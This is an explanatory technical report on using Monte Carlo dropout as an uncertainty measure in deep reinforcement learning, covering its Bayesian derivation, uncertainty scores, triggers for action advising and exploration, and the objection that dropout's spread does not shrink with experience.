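# Dropout-based uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning and its use to trigger decisions

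## What it means for a learning agent to be uncertain, and to act on it

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program that makes the decisions, called the agent, normally picks its next move in the same way whether it has met a situation thousands of times or never, because the network's output does not reflect how much experience it is based on. Dropout-based uncertainty is one attempt to supply this information. The agent runs its network several times on the same input, each time with a random share of the network's units switched off, and measures how much the outputs differ. Researchers have used this number to trigger decisions. When it rises above some level, the agent asks a more competent agent what to do, gives up control, or changes how it explores.

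### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, which may be zero or negative. In a video game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is the change in score. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. This is hard because feedback on an action may arrive thousands of steps later, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. By convention, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now.

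A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent with correct Q-values has an easy life: it looks up the current state and takes the action with the highest number. To learn the numbers, it uses a relation known as the Bellman equation, in which r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state:

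Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · (highest Q-value available in s′) ]

Suppose the agent values a move at 8. It makes the move, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state whose best action it values at 10. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the agent shifts its estimate from 8 part of the way towards 10.9. That target is partly a guess, since it includes the agent's own estimate of future rewards.

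For a small problem, the agent can keep its Q-values in a table. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), and trained it on games for the Atari 2600 console. The network takes in the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each available action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared gap between its prediction and the target. The 2013 agent beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that a version released two years later, also from DeepMind, outperformed previous methods on 43 of 49 games.

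Two techniques keep this training stable. The first is a replay buffer, a large store of past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent learns from random samples of this store instead of from its latest experience, so it can use each experience many times and avoid learning from long runs of nearly identical frames. Random sampling also weakens a feedback loop in which the agent's current behavior affects what it sees next and so what it learns. Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance dropped severely when they disabled replay.

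The other device is the target network. In the 2013 algorithm, the network under training also supplied the targets, so each update changed the targets along with the predictions. Later versions compute the targets from a frozen copy of the network that is refreshed only occasionally; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives every 10,000 steps as an example.

A DQN agent must also try actions it does not yet value highly, or it will never discover which of them are good. Mnih and colleagues used a rule called epsilon-greedy, in which the agent moves at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there. Under this rule, the agent moves at random as often on screens it has mastered as on screens it has never seen. The rule still works with DQN because Q-learning is "off-policy",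 which means the agent can learn the value of the best actions from data produced by some other behaviour. The buffer may therefore hold random moves, or moves that somebody else recommended.

### Ignorance and chance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and more data cannot remove it. A gambler who has thrown a fair die a million times knows the average throw to within a few thousandths but still can't predict the next one, and another million throws would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more data reduces it. Suppose a gambler has pulled the lever of an unfamiliar slot machine twice, getting nothing on one pull and ten coins on the other. The machine's average payout might be five coins, or it might be a tenth of a coin. The slot machine has aleatoric uncertainty as well, because even after a million pulls the gambler would know its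 average payout but not the next one.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, concede that the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to decide on the spot, since it can only act on its best guess. The difference matters when the agent can refuse, postpone the decision or gather more information. An agent that may ask for help has these options, and it would waste a question by asking how a die will land, because the helper can't predict that either.

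The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also matters for exploration. Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) argue in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that epistemic uncertainty can direct an agent towards poorly known states, while aleatoric uncertainty can be irrelevant to exploration or even harm it. An agent that sought out whatever it could not predict would keep playing dice, even though it could never learn to predict the rolls. For an agent that must avoid risk, however, the randomness of the outcome can be the more informative quantity. The kind of uncertainty a score should measure therefore depends on how the agent will use the score.

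More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if the data bear on the question, a limit that matters in practice for reinforcement learning. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training examples come from one place and the question concerns another. A hidden coin flip fixes the answer at the second place and has no effect on the first. More examples from the first place never reduce the uncertainty, but a single observation at the second removes it. If a small fraction of the examples does come from the second place, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) similarly argues that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to some stated resource. For a reinforcement learning agent, that resource is visits to the state in question. The agent gathers its own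 data, so a hundred thousand more steps through familiar rooms may teach it nothing about the room behind a door it never opens.

### Counting visits, and where counting stops working

When the states are few, measuring ignorance takes nothing more than a tally. Let the payoff of an action vary randomly around its true average with a standard deviation of 1. After n tries, the average the agent has observed typically misses the true one by about 1/√n, a quantity statisticians call the standard error. It is 0.5 after 4 visits and 0.1 after 100. Halving it always takes four times as many visits. An agent at a fork in a corridor might hold this table:

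| Action | Visits | Average payoff so far | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Right | 4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Left looks better by 0.2, but the estimate for right could easily be off by more than that, so trying right again is worthwhile. Some exploration methods build this reasoning into the agent's values. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes one that adds a bonus of β/√n to the estimated value of each action, where β is a constant that sets how strongly the agent favours unfamiliar actions. Here left would get a tenth of β and right would get half of it. Because the bonus enters the Bellman equation, it also raises the value of states that lead towards the rarely tried action. Such methods come with mathematical guarantees on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour.

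The guarantees are of little use to an agent that learns from a screen. A DQN's input consists of 28,224 pixel values, and changing any one of them makes a different state. In the game *Freeway*, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The cars are in different positions each time the chicken reaches the far side, so an agent that counted exact screens would record a new state even if it had made the crossing a thousand times. Bellemare and colleagues, who work with *Freeway*, observe that in large environments the count is almost always zero, so it cannot be used to distinguish familiar situations from new ones.

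The Q-network generalises, so its Q-values for a new screen will probably be sensible if the screen resembles earlier ones. If the screen resembles nothing in the buffer, the network still outputs one number per action, with nothing to indicate whether that number is based on relevant experience. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a trained network that wrongly labelled one photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%. The agent needs a substitute for the count that carries over from one screen to similar ones. Researchers have tried novelty detectors, the disagreement between several separately trained networks, and dropout.

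### Dropout as a guard against overfitting

Dropout was originally a way to reduce overfitting, which happens when a large network with little training data fits accidental features of its examples along with the pattern, and then does badly on new cases. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed omitting each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) at random with probability 0.5 every time the network processes a training example. A unit then can't rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes, so it learns to detect something useful in many combinations. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random fifth of the input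 pixels reduced it to about 110.

In this original form dropout stops when training stops. All the units then take part, and their outgoing weights are only half as large, to make up for there being twice as many active units as before. A unit that used to send a signal of 6 on half the passes, and nothing on the rest, now sends 3 on every pass. With a general dropout rate p, the probability that a unit is off, the factor is 1 − p. (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, use the letter p for the opposite, the probability that a unit stays on, which is an easy way to misread a formula.)

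Srivastava and colleagues treat each random pattern of missing units as a "thinned" network. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ thinned networks that share one set of weights, and the full network with scaled-down weights approximates the average of their predictions. This approximation takes little computation and predicts well, but it discards the spread around the average, so the same image always gives the same output. Researchers began only in 2015 to propose leaving dropout on after training and treating the spread as a measure of uncertainty.

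### The parts of a trigger

An uncertainty score affects behaviour only when a rule connects the two. Such a trigger has three parts: a score for the current state, a threshold, and a response when the score crosses the threshold. Visit counts are enough to build one. Suppose the score is the standard error, 1/√n after n visits to a state, the threshold is 0.2, and the response is to ask for advice. The agent will ask in a given state until it has visited 25 times, when the score reaches 0.2. Any score that replaces this one must fall with experience in a similar way, or the agent will keep asking about things it learned long ago.

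The first two parts match the account in Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), *When should agents explore?*, where the agent computes one number at each step as a proxy for uncertainty and uses it to decide whether to start exploring. Their score compares what the agent expected some steps ago with what has happened since, and does not use dropout. If the agent valued its position at 20, has since collected 5 points and now values its position at 12, the total is 3 points less than it expected, so the score is 3 (leaving discounting aside). Either bad luck or ignorance can cause such a gap, so the score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Still, it helped in one comparison on the Atari games *Frostbite* and *Gravitar*, where two agents each spent a tenth of their time exploring, in bursts of ten steps. One spaced its bursts evenly, and the other, which used the score to decide when to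 begin them, learned clearly better. This is evidence that timing matters, though it comes from one setting with only three training runs per game.

Pîslar and colleagues found a fixed threshold impractical because the size of their score depends on how large and how frequent a game's rewards are, and it can shrink as the agent's predictions improve. A threshold that works in the first hour of training may never be reached in the tenth. *VDSC* (2024), which describes a later method for timing exploration, reports the same problem. Both methods adjust the threshold to recent scores so that the trigger fires at a chosen average rate. This solves the problem of scale, but the agent will then explore just as often when it knows nearly everything as when it knows nearly nothing, unless something else lowers the rate. The threshold only identifies which states are most uncertain relative to recent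 ones, not whether they are uncertain enough to justify exploring.

The consequences of a mistake depend on how the agent responds to its uncertainty. If it asks a needless question, it uses up one of the limited number it can ask. If it hands control to a human or a backup program unnecessarily, it wastes their time, but if it fails to hand over control when it should, it may crash. If it explores unnecessarily, it loses some reward but may still learn something.

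### Teacher, student and advice budget

Much of the work on uncertainty triggers in deep reinforcement learning uses a set-up called action advising, in which a teacher agent suggests actions to a student agent while the student learns. Torrey and Taylor introduced it in 2013 in *Teaching on a Budget*. The teacher can give advice only a limited number of times, a limit called the advice budget. In their experiments on Pac-Man and on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the student received it.

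Teacher and student need only a common set of actions and a way to communicate, as *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. They need not share a network design or even a learning method. The teacher names an action without sharing its weights or Q-values. The student carries out the action, and with a DQN student the result goes into the replay buffer like any other transition. In Torrey and Taylor's version, the teacher chooses when to advise. In the student-initiated version, where an uncertainty trigger fits naturally, the student decides when to use its advice budget.

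An uncertainty trigger has to compete with simpler rules such as importance advising, which *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes for the case where the teacher decides when to give advice. The teacher advises when the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values in a state exceeds a threshold. If those values run from 9.8 to 10, the choice of action hardly matters, but if they run from −5 to 10, it matters a great deal. A student's uncertainty score doesn't measure how much the choice matters, so it can be high even in a state where every action leads to the same result.

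Early advising is simpler still, since it spends the whole budget on the first states the student meets. According to *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), it is a strong baseline because early samples have more influence on what a deep reinforcement learning agent later learns. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation* adds that good early transitions stabilize the Q-value targets, and that a student who follows the teacher without interruption is more likely to reach states it would otherwise need long exploration to find. However, a small budget may be wasted on near-identical opening screens and run out before the student reaches anything difficult.

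An uncertainty trigger is meant to save some of that advice for later. But almost every state is unfamiliar at the start of training, so a trigger with a low threshold fires nearly every time and is effectively early advising. It can do better only if its uncertainty score drops quickly for the opening screens and is still high when the student first reaches a hard screen.

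## 2015–2016: dropout reinterpreted as a measure of uncertainty

A trigger for a deep network needs an uncertainty score that can replace 1/√n without any counting. In 2015, Gal and Ghahramani at the University of Cambridge argued that any network trained with dropout could already supply one. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (published in 2016) starts from the overconfidence already seen in image classifiers, which arises because ordinary training picks a single value for every weight and the network extrapolates from those values. A Bayesian treatment instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Where the data leave several settings of the weights plausible, those settings make different predictions, and the amount they disagree measures the model's uncertainty.

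### From a prior over weights to the ordinary dropout loss

The derivation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes the weights before any data arrive. Each weight gets a normal distribution centred on zero with variance 1/l². The constant l, the prior length-scale, expresses how smooth one expects the function to be: a large l favours small weights and outputs that change slowly. The model also assumes that each observed value y equals the network's output plus normally distributed noise with variance 1/τ (tau), so a large τ means precise observations. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, with W standing for all the weights:

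posterior(W given the data) ∝ probability(data given W) × prior(W)

To predict the output for a new input, one would average the predictions from every possible setting of the weights W, each weighted by its posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network, because it is an integral with one dimension per weight and no closed-form solution.

Variational inference, a standard way round the problem, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q until the two are as close as possible. Dropout enters through the choice of q. Let M be the matrix of weights between one layer and the next, with column j holding all the weights that leave unit j. To draw a random matrix W from q, set each column of M to zero with probability p and leave the other columns alone:

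W = M · diag(z), where zⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p

Suppose unit 3 has two outgoing weights, 0.5 and −1.2, and the dropout probability p is 0.1. Under q, this pair is (0.5, −1.2) nine times out of ten and (0, 0) otherwise. Zeroing the column has the same effect as switching off unit 3, so running the network with a W drawn from q is the same as running it once with dropout. Once p is set, fitting q means adjusting the entries of M.

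Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q / posterior) over draws from q and equals zero when the two distributions match. This expression still contains the unknown posterior. A standard rearrangement shows, however, that the q with the smallest divergence also minimises a quantity in which the posterior no longer appears:

−(average over q of log probability(data given W)) + KL(q ‖ prior)

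The first term is small when weights drawn from q predict the data well, and the second grows as q moves away from the prior.

Both terms turn into something familiar. For the data term, draw one random mask per training example instead of averaging over all masks. Since the noise is normal, the negative log probability of an example is then τ/2 times its squared error, plus a constant. The KL term, when the layers have many units, is approximately (1 − p)l²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M, plus another constant. Dividing everything by τN, where N is the number of training examples, gives

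loss = (1/2N) · Σ (y − ŷ)² + [(1 − p) l² / 2Nτ] · Σ M²

where ŷ is the network's output on a pass with dropout. The first part is the squared error that ordinary dropout training minimises. The other is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, which practitioners add with a coefficient λ (lambda) of their choosing. The two recipes coincide when

λ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nτ)

Anyone who trains a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore fitting q, whether they intend to or not, and can estimate an old network's uncertainty without retraining it. Gal and Ghahramani first derived this result for a deep Gaussian process, a chain of probability distributions over functions, and set out each step in an appendix (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), derives it directly for a network with a prior over its weights.

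### What the derivation requires

Interpreting dropout as a measure of uncertainty requires dropout before every layer of weights. Networks that process images usually have it only near the end, so the earlier layers count as fixed and contribute nothing to the spread of outputs across random passes. If the early layers of an agent that learns from a screen map an unfamiliar screen to nearly the same features as a familiar one, the spread will be nearly the same too. Gal found that adding dropout after every convolution (a layer that scans an image for local patterns) worked badly when dropout was switched off after training, as is usual, but worked well when the outputs were averaged over random passes.

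The layers also have to be wide, because the approximation of the KL term improves with the number of units. Gal shows that the match is exact under an unusual prior that allows the weights only a finite set of values.

The formula for λ is harder to satisfy in reinforcement learning. It ties the weight decay to N, so doubling the data should halve λ. A replay buffer fills over thousands of steps while λ normally stays fixed, so the prior or the noise level that λ implies keeps changing during training. The theory also treats y as an observation with constant noise, whereas the targets in Q-learning include the agent's own estimate of future rewards. The spread of a Q-network's predictions can still be computed, but these mismatches weaken the claim that it approximates a posterior in the sense of the derivation.

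Gal notes that well-calibrated estimates require tuning the dropout rate p as well as the weights, for example by trying several values on held-out data. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that tuning by hand is even harder for an agent, because its data change as it learns. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) presents a method that learns the rate during training. If p is fixed, each column of M has the same probability of being dropped no matter how much data arrive, and this became the basis of the main objection to the Bayesian interpretation.

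### Mean and variance from repeated passes

After training, Monte Carlo dropout consists of leaving dropout on, running the same input T times with fresh random masks, and collecting the outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. For a single output, the estimates are

mean ≈ (1/T) · Σ ŷₜ

variance ≈ 1/τ + [ (1/T) · Σ ŷₜ² − mean² ]

The term 1/τ is the aleatoric part, the noise in the observations. The bracket is the variance of the T outputs around their mean, which is the epistemic part under the Bayesian reading. Uncertainty scores in reinforcement learning normally keep only the bracket. Because τ is constant in this model, leaving out 1/τ lowers every state's score by the same amount and doesn't change how the states rank.

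Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, predicting well beyond the end of the record. No model captured the seasonal cycle. At one distant point, a network with dropout switched off predicted a nonsensical value with no indication of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout also got the value wrong, but its passes disagreed widely. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the spread grew with distance from the data, while with tanh units, whose output levels off, it stayed bounded. A threshold that works for one network may therefore be too high for another trained on the same data.

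They also compared dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets. Dropout gave the best or equal-best predictions on every dataset except one (the resistance of yacht hulls), and it scored best on all ten under a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence. These results support using the spread for prediction on fixed datasets, but they provide little evidence about an agent whose data and targets both change.

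Gal and Ghahramani state that the dropout model's uncertainty is not calibrated, even in prediction problems. Its spread can grow with the size of the outputs, and its scale can differ between datasets. They suggest ranking a new score against the scores of existing data. A standard deviation of 5 is high if nearly all other points lie between 0.2 and 2, but low if most lie between 10 and 15. An adaptive threshold could use the same comparison. Variational methods also tend to understate uncertainty, because the KL divergence penalizes the approximating distribution q heavily for covering settings that the posterior rules out and only lightly for missing settings that it allows. In a test on solar irradiance, where the network had to fill gaps in a record, the dropout model was overconfident. Gal judged that this understatement did little harm in practice, but it would make a trigger with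 a fixed threshold fire too rarely.

### Two scores for an agent

A Q-network has one output per action, so repeated passes give one variance per action, and a trigger needs a single number for the state. The usual choice is the average:

score(s) = average over actions a of [ variance over passes of Q(s, a) ]

Suppose an agent with two actions runs its network five times on the same state:

| Pass | Q-value of action A | Q-value of action B | Higher |
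|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | B |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | B |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | A |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.0 | B |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 | tie |
| Variance | 0.02 | 2.0 | |

For action A, the squared distances from the mean are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0.10, so the variance is 0.10 / 5 = 0.02. For action B, they are 1, 1, 0, 4 and 4, so the variance is 10 / 5 = 2.0. The score is the average of the two variances, (0.02 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.01. An agent that compared only the means would rate the two actions equally. The score shows that the network is uncertain about the state, but not that nearly all of the uncertainty is about B.

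Averaging over actions can also hide high uncertainty about one of them. If the same agent had 18 actions, 17 as certain as A and one as uncertain as B, the score would be 0.13. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which measures disagreement within an ensemble instead of using dropout, argues for aggregating over actions because epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the state as a whole and the aggregate is more stable. That is reasonable for deciding whether to ask for help in a state, but less so when the agent is about to take action A, for which its uncertainty is low. Some agents avoid the issue because they have a critic, a network that estimates one value for the state. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) uses the variance of the critic's output over dropout passes,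 and chooses dropout over an ensemble because it is simpler and takes less computation to train.

Like the score of Pîslar and colleagues, the variance depends on the size of the rewards, so multiplying all of a game's points by 10 would make the variance 100 times as large.

The other common score suits agents whose network outputs a probability for each action. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one action has probability 1 and largest when all actions are equally likely. (In this formula p is an action's probability and not the dropout rate.) The score is the mutual information between the action choice and the dropout mask, meaning how much knowing the mask would tell an observer about the action:

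score(s) = H(action probabilities averaged over passes) − average over passes of H(action probabilities)

Gal illustrates it with a classifier that sorts dogs from cats. The same three cases for an agent that can go left or right come out as follows, using natural logarithms:

| Probabilities of (left, right) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) on every pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
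| (0.5, 0.5) on every pass | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (1, 0) on half the passes, (0, 1) on the rest | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, every version of the network gives the options equal probability, perhaps because both routes round an obstacle are equally good. In the bottom row, each version strongly favours one option, but the versions favour different ones, as one would expect where training has not fully determined the weights. The entropy of the averaged probabilities does not distinguish these two cases. Gal also describes a cruder score, the share of passes that do not select the most common option.

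Mutual information does not change with the size of the rewards and cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so a threshold for it transfers more easily between tasks. However, it is zero whenever every pass assigns the same probabilities to the actions, even if the passes disagree widely about how much reward will follow.

Both scores are in current use. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) adds the mutual information of a simulated driver's action to the standard deviation of its value estimate, using five passes at a dropout rate of 0.2. The sum covers doubt about both what to do and how good the situation is. But the standard deviation is in units of reward and the mutual information has no units, so the size of the rewards decides which part dominates.

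In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) use dropout to decide when to consult a language model, with 100 passes and the same rate of 0.2. They write mutual information in an equivalent form, as the average KL divergence between each pass's action probabilities and the overall average, and their trigger adds the average entropy back in. By definition, the sum is the entropy of the average, so the trigger fires as readily in the middle row of the table as in the bottom one. Monteiro and colleagues intend this, arguing that a language model's general knowledge can help to break ties as well as fill gaps.

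Gal reports an early test, on handwritten digits, of whether the distinction helps when a system uses its uncertainty score to request labels. A network began with 20 labelled images and repeatedly requested labels for the 10 it was least sure about. Reaching 5% error took 90 rounds with random requests, 53 with entropy from a single pass without dropout, 36 with dropout and mutual information, and 35 with dropout and plain entropy. Repeated passes clearly helped, but separating the two kinds of uncertainty did not, probably because few handwritten digits are ambiguous and there was little aleatoric uncertainty to remove. Environments with more randomness would be a harder test.

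### Exploration with a single random pass

Gal and Ghahramani's reinforcement learning experiment used Thompson sampling instead of either score. This method, from 1933, draws one model at random from those that the evidence leaves plausible and acts as if it were true. With dropout, this takes a single pass per decision. The agent draws a mask, computes its Q-values and takes the action with the highest. In the five-pass example, the agent would choose A if it drew mask 1 or 4 and B if it drew any other. If one action is best under every mask, the agent always takes it. Exploration therefore concentrates on states where the best action depends on the mask, which epsilon-greedy cannot do.

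The simulated agent moved in a two-dimensional world. It had nine eyes pointing ahead at different angles, each sensing one pixel in three colours, and five actions that controlled two motors. It earned a reward for reaching a red circle, a penalty for reaching a green one, and small rewards for walking straight and not facing walls. Both versions of the agent used the same small Q-network, with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, a replay buffer of 30,000 transitions and a discount factor of 0.7. One version explored by epsilon-greedy, while the other applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 before every weight layer and explored by Thompson sampling. The dropout version's training updates also used one random mask at a time.

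After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 batches, while the epsilon-greedy agent took 175. Later it was less clear which agent was better, because the dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani said this was because it kept making random choices while the epsilon-greedy agent was only exploiting what it knew.

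The sevenfold gap is partly due to the baseline, whose ε fell linearly from 1 to 0.05 over about 190,000 steps. If the decay ended around the 1,000th batch, as the explanation for the plateau suggests, the epsilon-greedy agent was still acting randomly most of the time at batch 175, regardless of what it had learned. A faster schedule might have closed much of the gap. The result shows that dropout noise is enough to explore a simple environment quickly, but it does not isolate the benefit of knowing where the agent is uncertain.

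Gal reports that Stadie and colleagues repeated the test in 2015 in a larger comparison, on Atari games that had proved difficult for DQN, with weaker results for dropout. After 100 epochs of training, Thompson sampling with dropout scored higher than epsilon-greedy DQN on seven games and lower on six. It learned faster on eight games and slower on five. The comparison also included Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions at random with probabilities that rise with their Q-values and reduces the randomness over time. Boltzmann exploration does not measure uncertainty, but it scored higher than dropout on eight games and lower on four, and learned faster on nine and slower on three. Gal again suggests that this was because dropout kept exploring after Boltzmann exploration had stopped, and proposes combining the two.

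Dropout did better when used to model how a physical system moves. PILCO learns such a model and plans with it, taking the model's uncertainty into account. Gal, with Rowan McAllister and Carl Rasmussen, replaced PILCO's statistical model with a dropout network and tested it on a cart that has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. They drew one dropout mask for each simulated trajectory and held it fixed, so that each trajectory followed a single consistent guess about the physics. The exploring agent in the two-dimensional world had instead drawn a new mask at every step, so its choices could be inconsistent from one move to the next. The dropout version usually balanced the pendulum within 20 to 25 trials. PILCO needed 6 or 7, and Gal estimates that two other deep reinforcement learning methods needed about 400 and 2,500. Much of the advantage over those two probably comes from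 planning with a learned model, and the comparison does not show how much dropout added.

### The cost of repeated passes

Thompson sampling takes no more computation than ordinary action selection, since it also runs the network once. An uncertainty score requires T passes for every state the agent checks. The passes are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel as a batch of T copies of the input. This adds little waiting time if the hardware has enough capacity, but the computation still grows by a factor of T. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites the parallel passes as the reason the approach is practical for a student deciding when to ask for advice.

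Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth figures and found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. The number a trigger needs depends on how much noise in the score it can tolerate. If the outputs are roughly normal, the variance estimated for a single action is typically off by about 70% with five passes and 14% with 100. Dividing by T, as in the five-pass example, makes the estimate too low on average, by a fifth when T is 5. Dividing by T − 1 corrects this and would raise the example's 1.01 to about 1.26. Mutual information estimated from T passes cannot exceed the natural logarithm of T, which is 1.61 for five passes, even for the driving agents of Marvi and colleagues, which choose among 91 actions.

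With few passes, an agent's uncertainty score for the same state can be above the threshold on one visit and below it on the next, even if the agent has learned nothing in between. Averaging over many actions reduces this noise if their errors are not strongly correlated, but the outputs of a single network share hidden units and therefore dropout masks, so their errors may be correlated. In practice, designers choose between a score that needs little computation but sometimes triggers at random and a steadier one that multiplies the computation for every decision.

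## 2016–2021: the objection that dropout's spread does not shrink with experience

A score that replaces 1/√n has to fall as the agent gains experience. In 2016 Ian Osband argued in a short note on risk and uncertainty in deep learning that dropout's spread does not fall in this way. He used "risk" for aleatoric uncertainty and "uncertainty" for epistemic uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) stated the objection as a lemma and corrected an error in the note's derivation.

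### Copying the data changes nothing

Train a network with dropout at a fixed rate p, choosing the weights θ that minimise

objective(θ) = average over examples and masks of [ loss ] + penalty(θ)

By Lemma 1 of the paper, duplicating every example and retraining the network does not change the distribution of its outputs over random masks.

Copying every example once doubles both the sum of the losses and the number of examples, so the average loss stays the same for every θ. The penalty does not depend on the data, so the whole objective is unchanged and the same weights minimise it. The masks still switch off units with probability p, and the outputs depend only on the weights and the mask, so their spread is unchanged too. The same argument holds for a million copies, and for any loss or network design.

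The lemma assumes that the penalty keeps the same weight relative to the average loss, however many examples there are, and that the dropout rate is set in advance. It also concerns a fully trained network. While an agent is still learning, its spread may change simply because training has not finished. Osband and colleagues concede that the lemma is somewhat contrived, since an agent never collects exact copies of its data. Still, an agent ought to be surer after seeing the same thing a thousand times than after seeing it once, and with dropout it is not.

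### One weight and one target

The smallest possible example shows what the spread depends on instead. Take a network with a single weight w and no other parameters. On each pass a switch z is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and the output is

w · z · x / (1 − p)

Dividing by 1 − p during training does the same job as scaling the weights down afterwards. The average output over passes is m = w·x, and the variance is m²·p/(1 − p). If the target is always y, the expected squared error is

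(y − m)² + m² · p/(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives m = y(1 − p), with variance y²p(1 − p). With y = 10 and p = 0.2, the trained network outputs 10 on 80% of passes and 0 on the other 20%, so its output has mean 8 and variance 16. Neither the mean nor the variance depends on the number of observations.

For comparison, suppose that a Bayesian fits the same weight, with x = 1, noise of variance 1 and a normal prior of variance 100 centred on zero. The posterior variance after n observations is 1/(n + 1/100):

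| Observations of y = 10 | Dropout mean | Dropout variance | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 9.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 8 | 16 | 10.00 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 16 | 10.00 | 0.0001 |

The square root of the posterior variance is almost exactly the 1/√n that an agent would get by counting visits.

Dropout's variance also grows with the square of y, whereas the posterior variance does not depend on y. This is a problem in reinforcement learning because Q-values usually rise as the agent improves, so its uncertainty score may rise too. A 2022 comparison covered later in this report found such a rise on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. When the target is 0, dropout's variance is 0, so an agent that has seen a single outcome worth nothing appears completely certain.

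Real networks use many units, which reduces the problem without removing it. If d units contribute equally to the output, the standard deviation divided by the mean is √(p/(d(1 − p))), as a similar calculation by Osband and colleagues implies. With 100 units and p = 0.2, this ratio is 5%, so a target of 10 has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The network's width and dropout rate determine the ratio. A penalty on the weights does not change it, because the penalty shrinks the mean and the standard deviation together.

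If the network in the example also has a bias (a constant added to its output, which dropout normally leaves alone), training can set the weight to zero and the bias to 10. The spread is then zero after one observation and after ten thousand. So the network may be far too uncertain or far too sure, depending on whether it has a bias.

### What a constant spread does to an agent's choices

Osband and colleagues consider a problem with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability one half and otherwise nothing, and the other gives the same reward slightly more often. An agent that explores by Thompson sampling with a proper posterior picks the worse action less and less often, so its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With dropout, there is always some chance that the mask switches off every unit that estimates the better action, and the agent then picks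 the worse one at least half the time. Its total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

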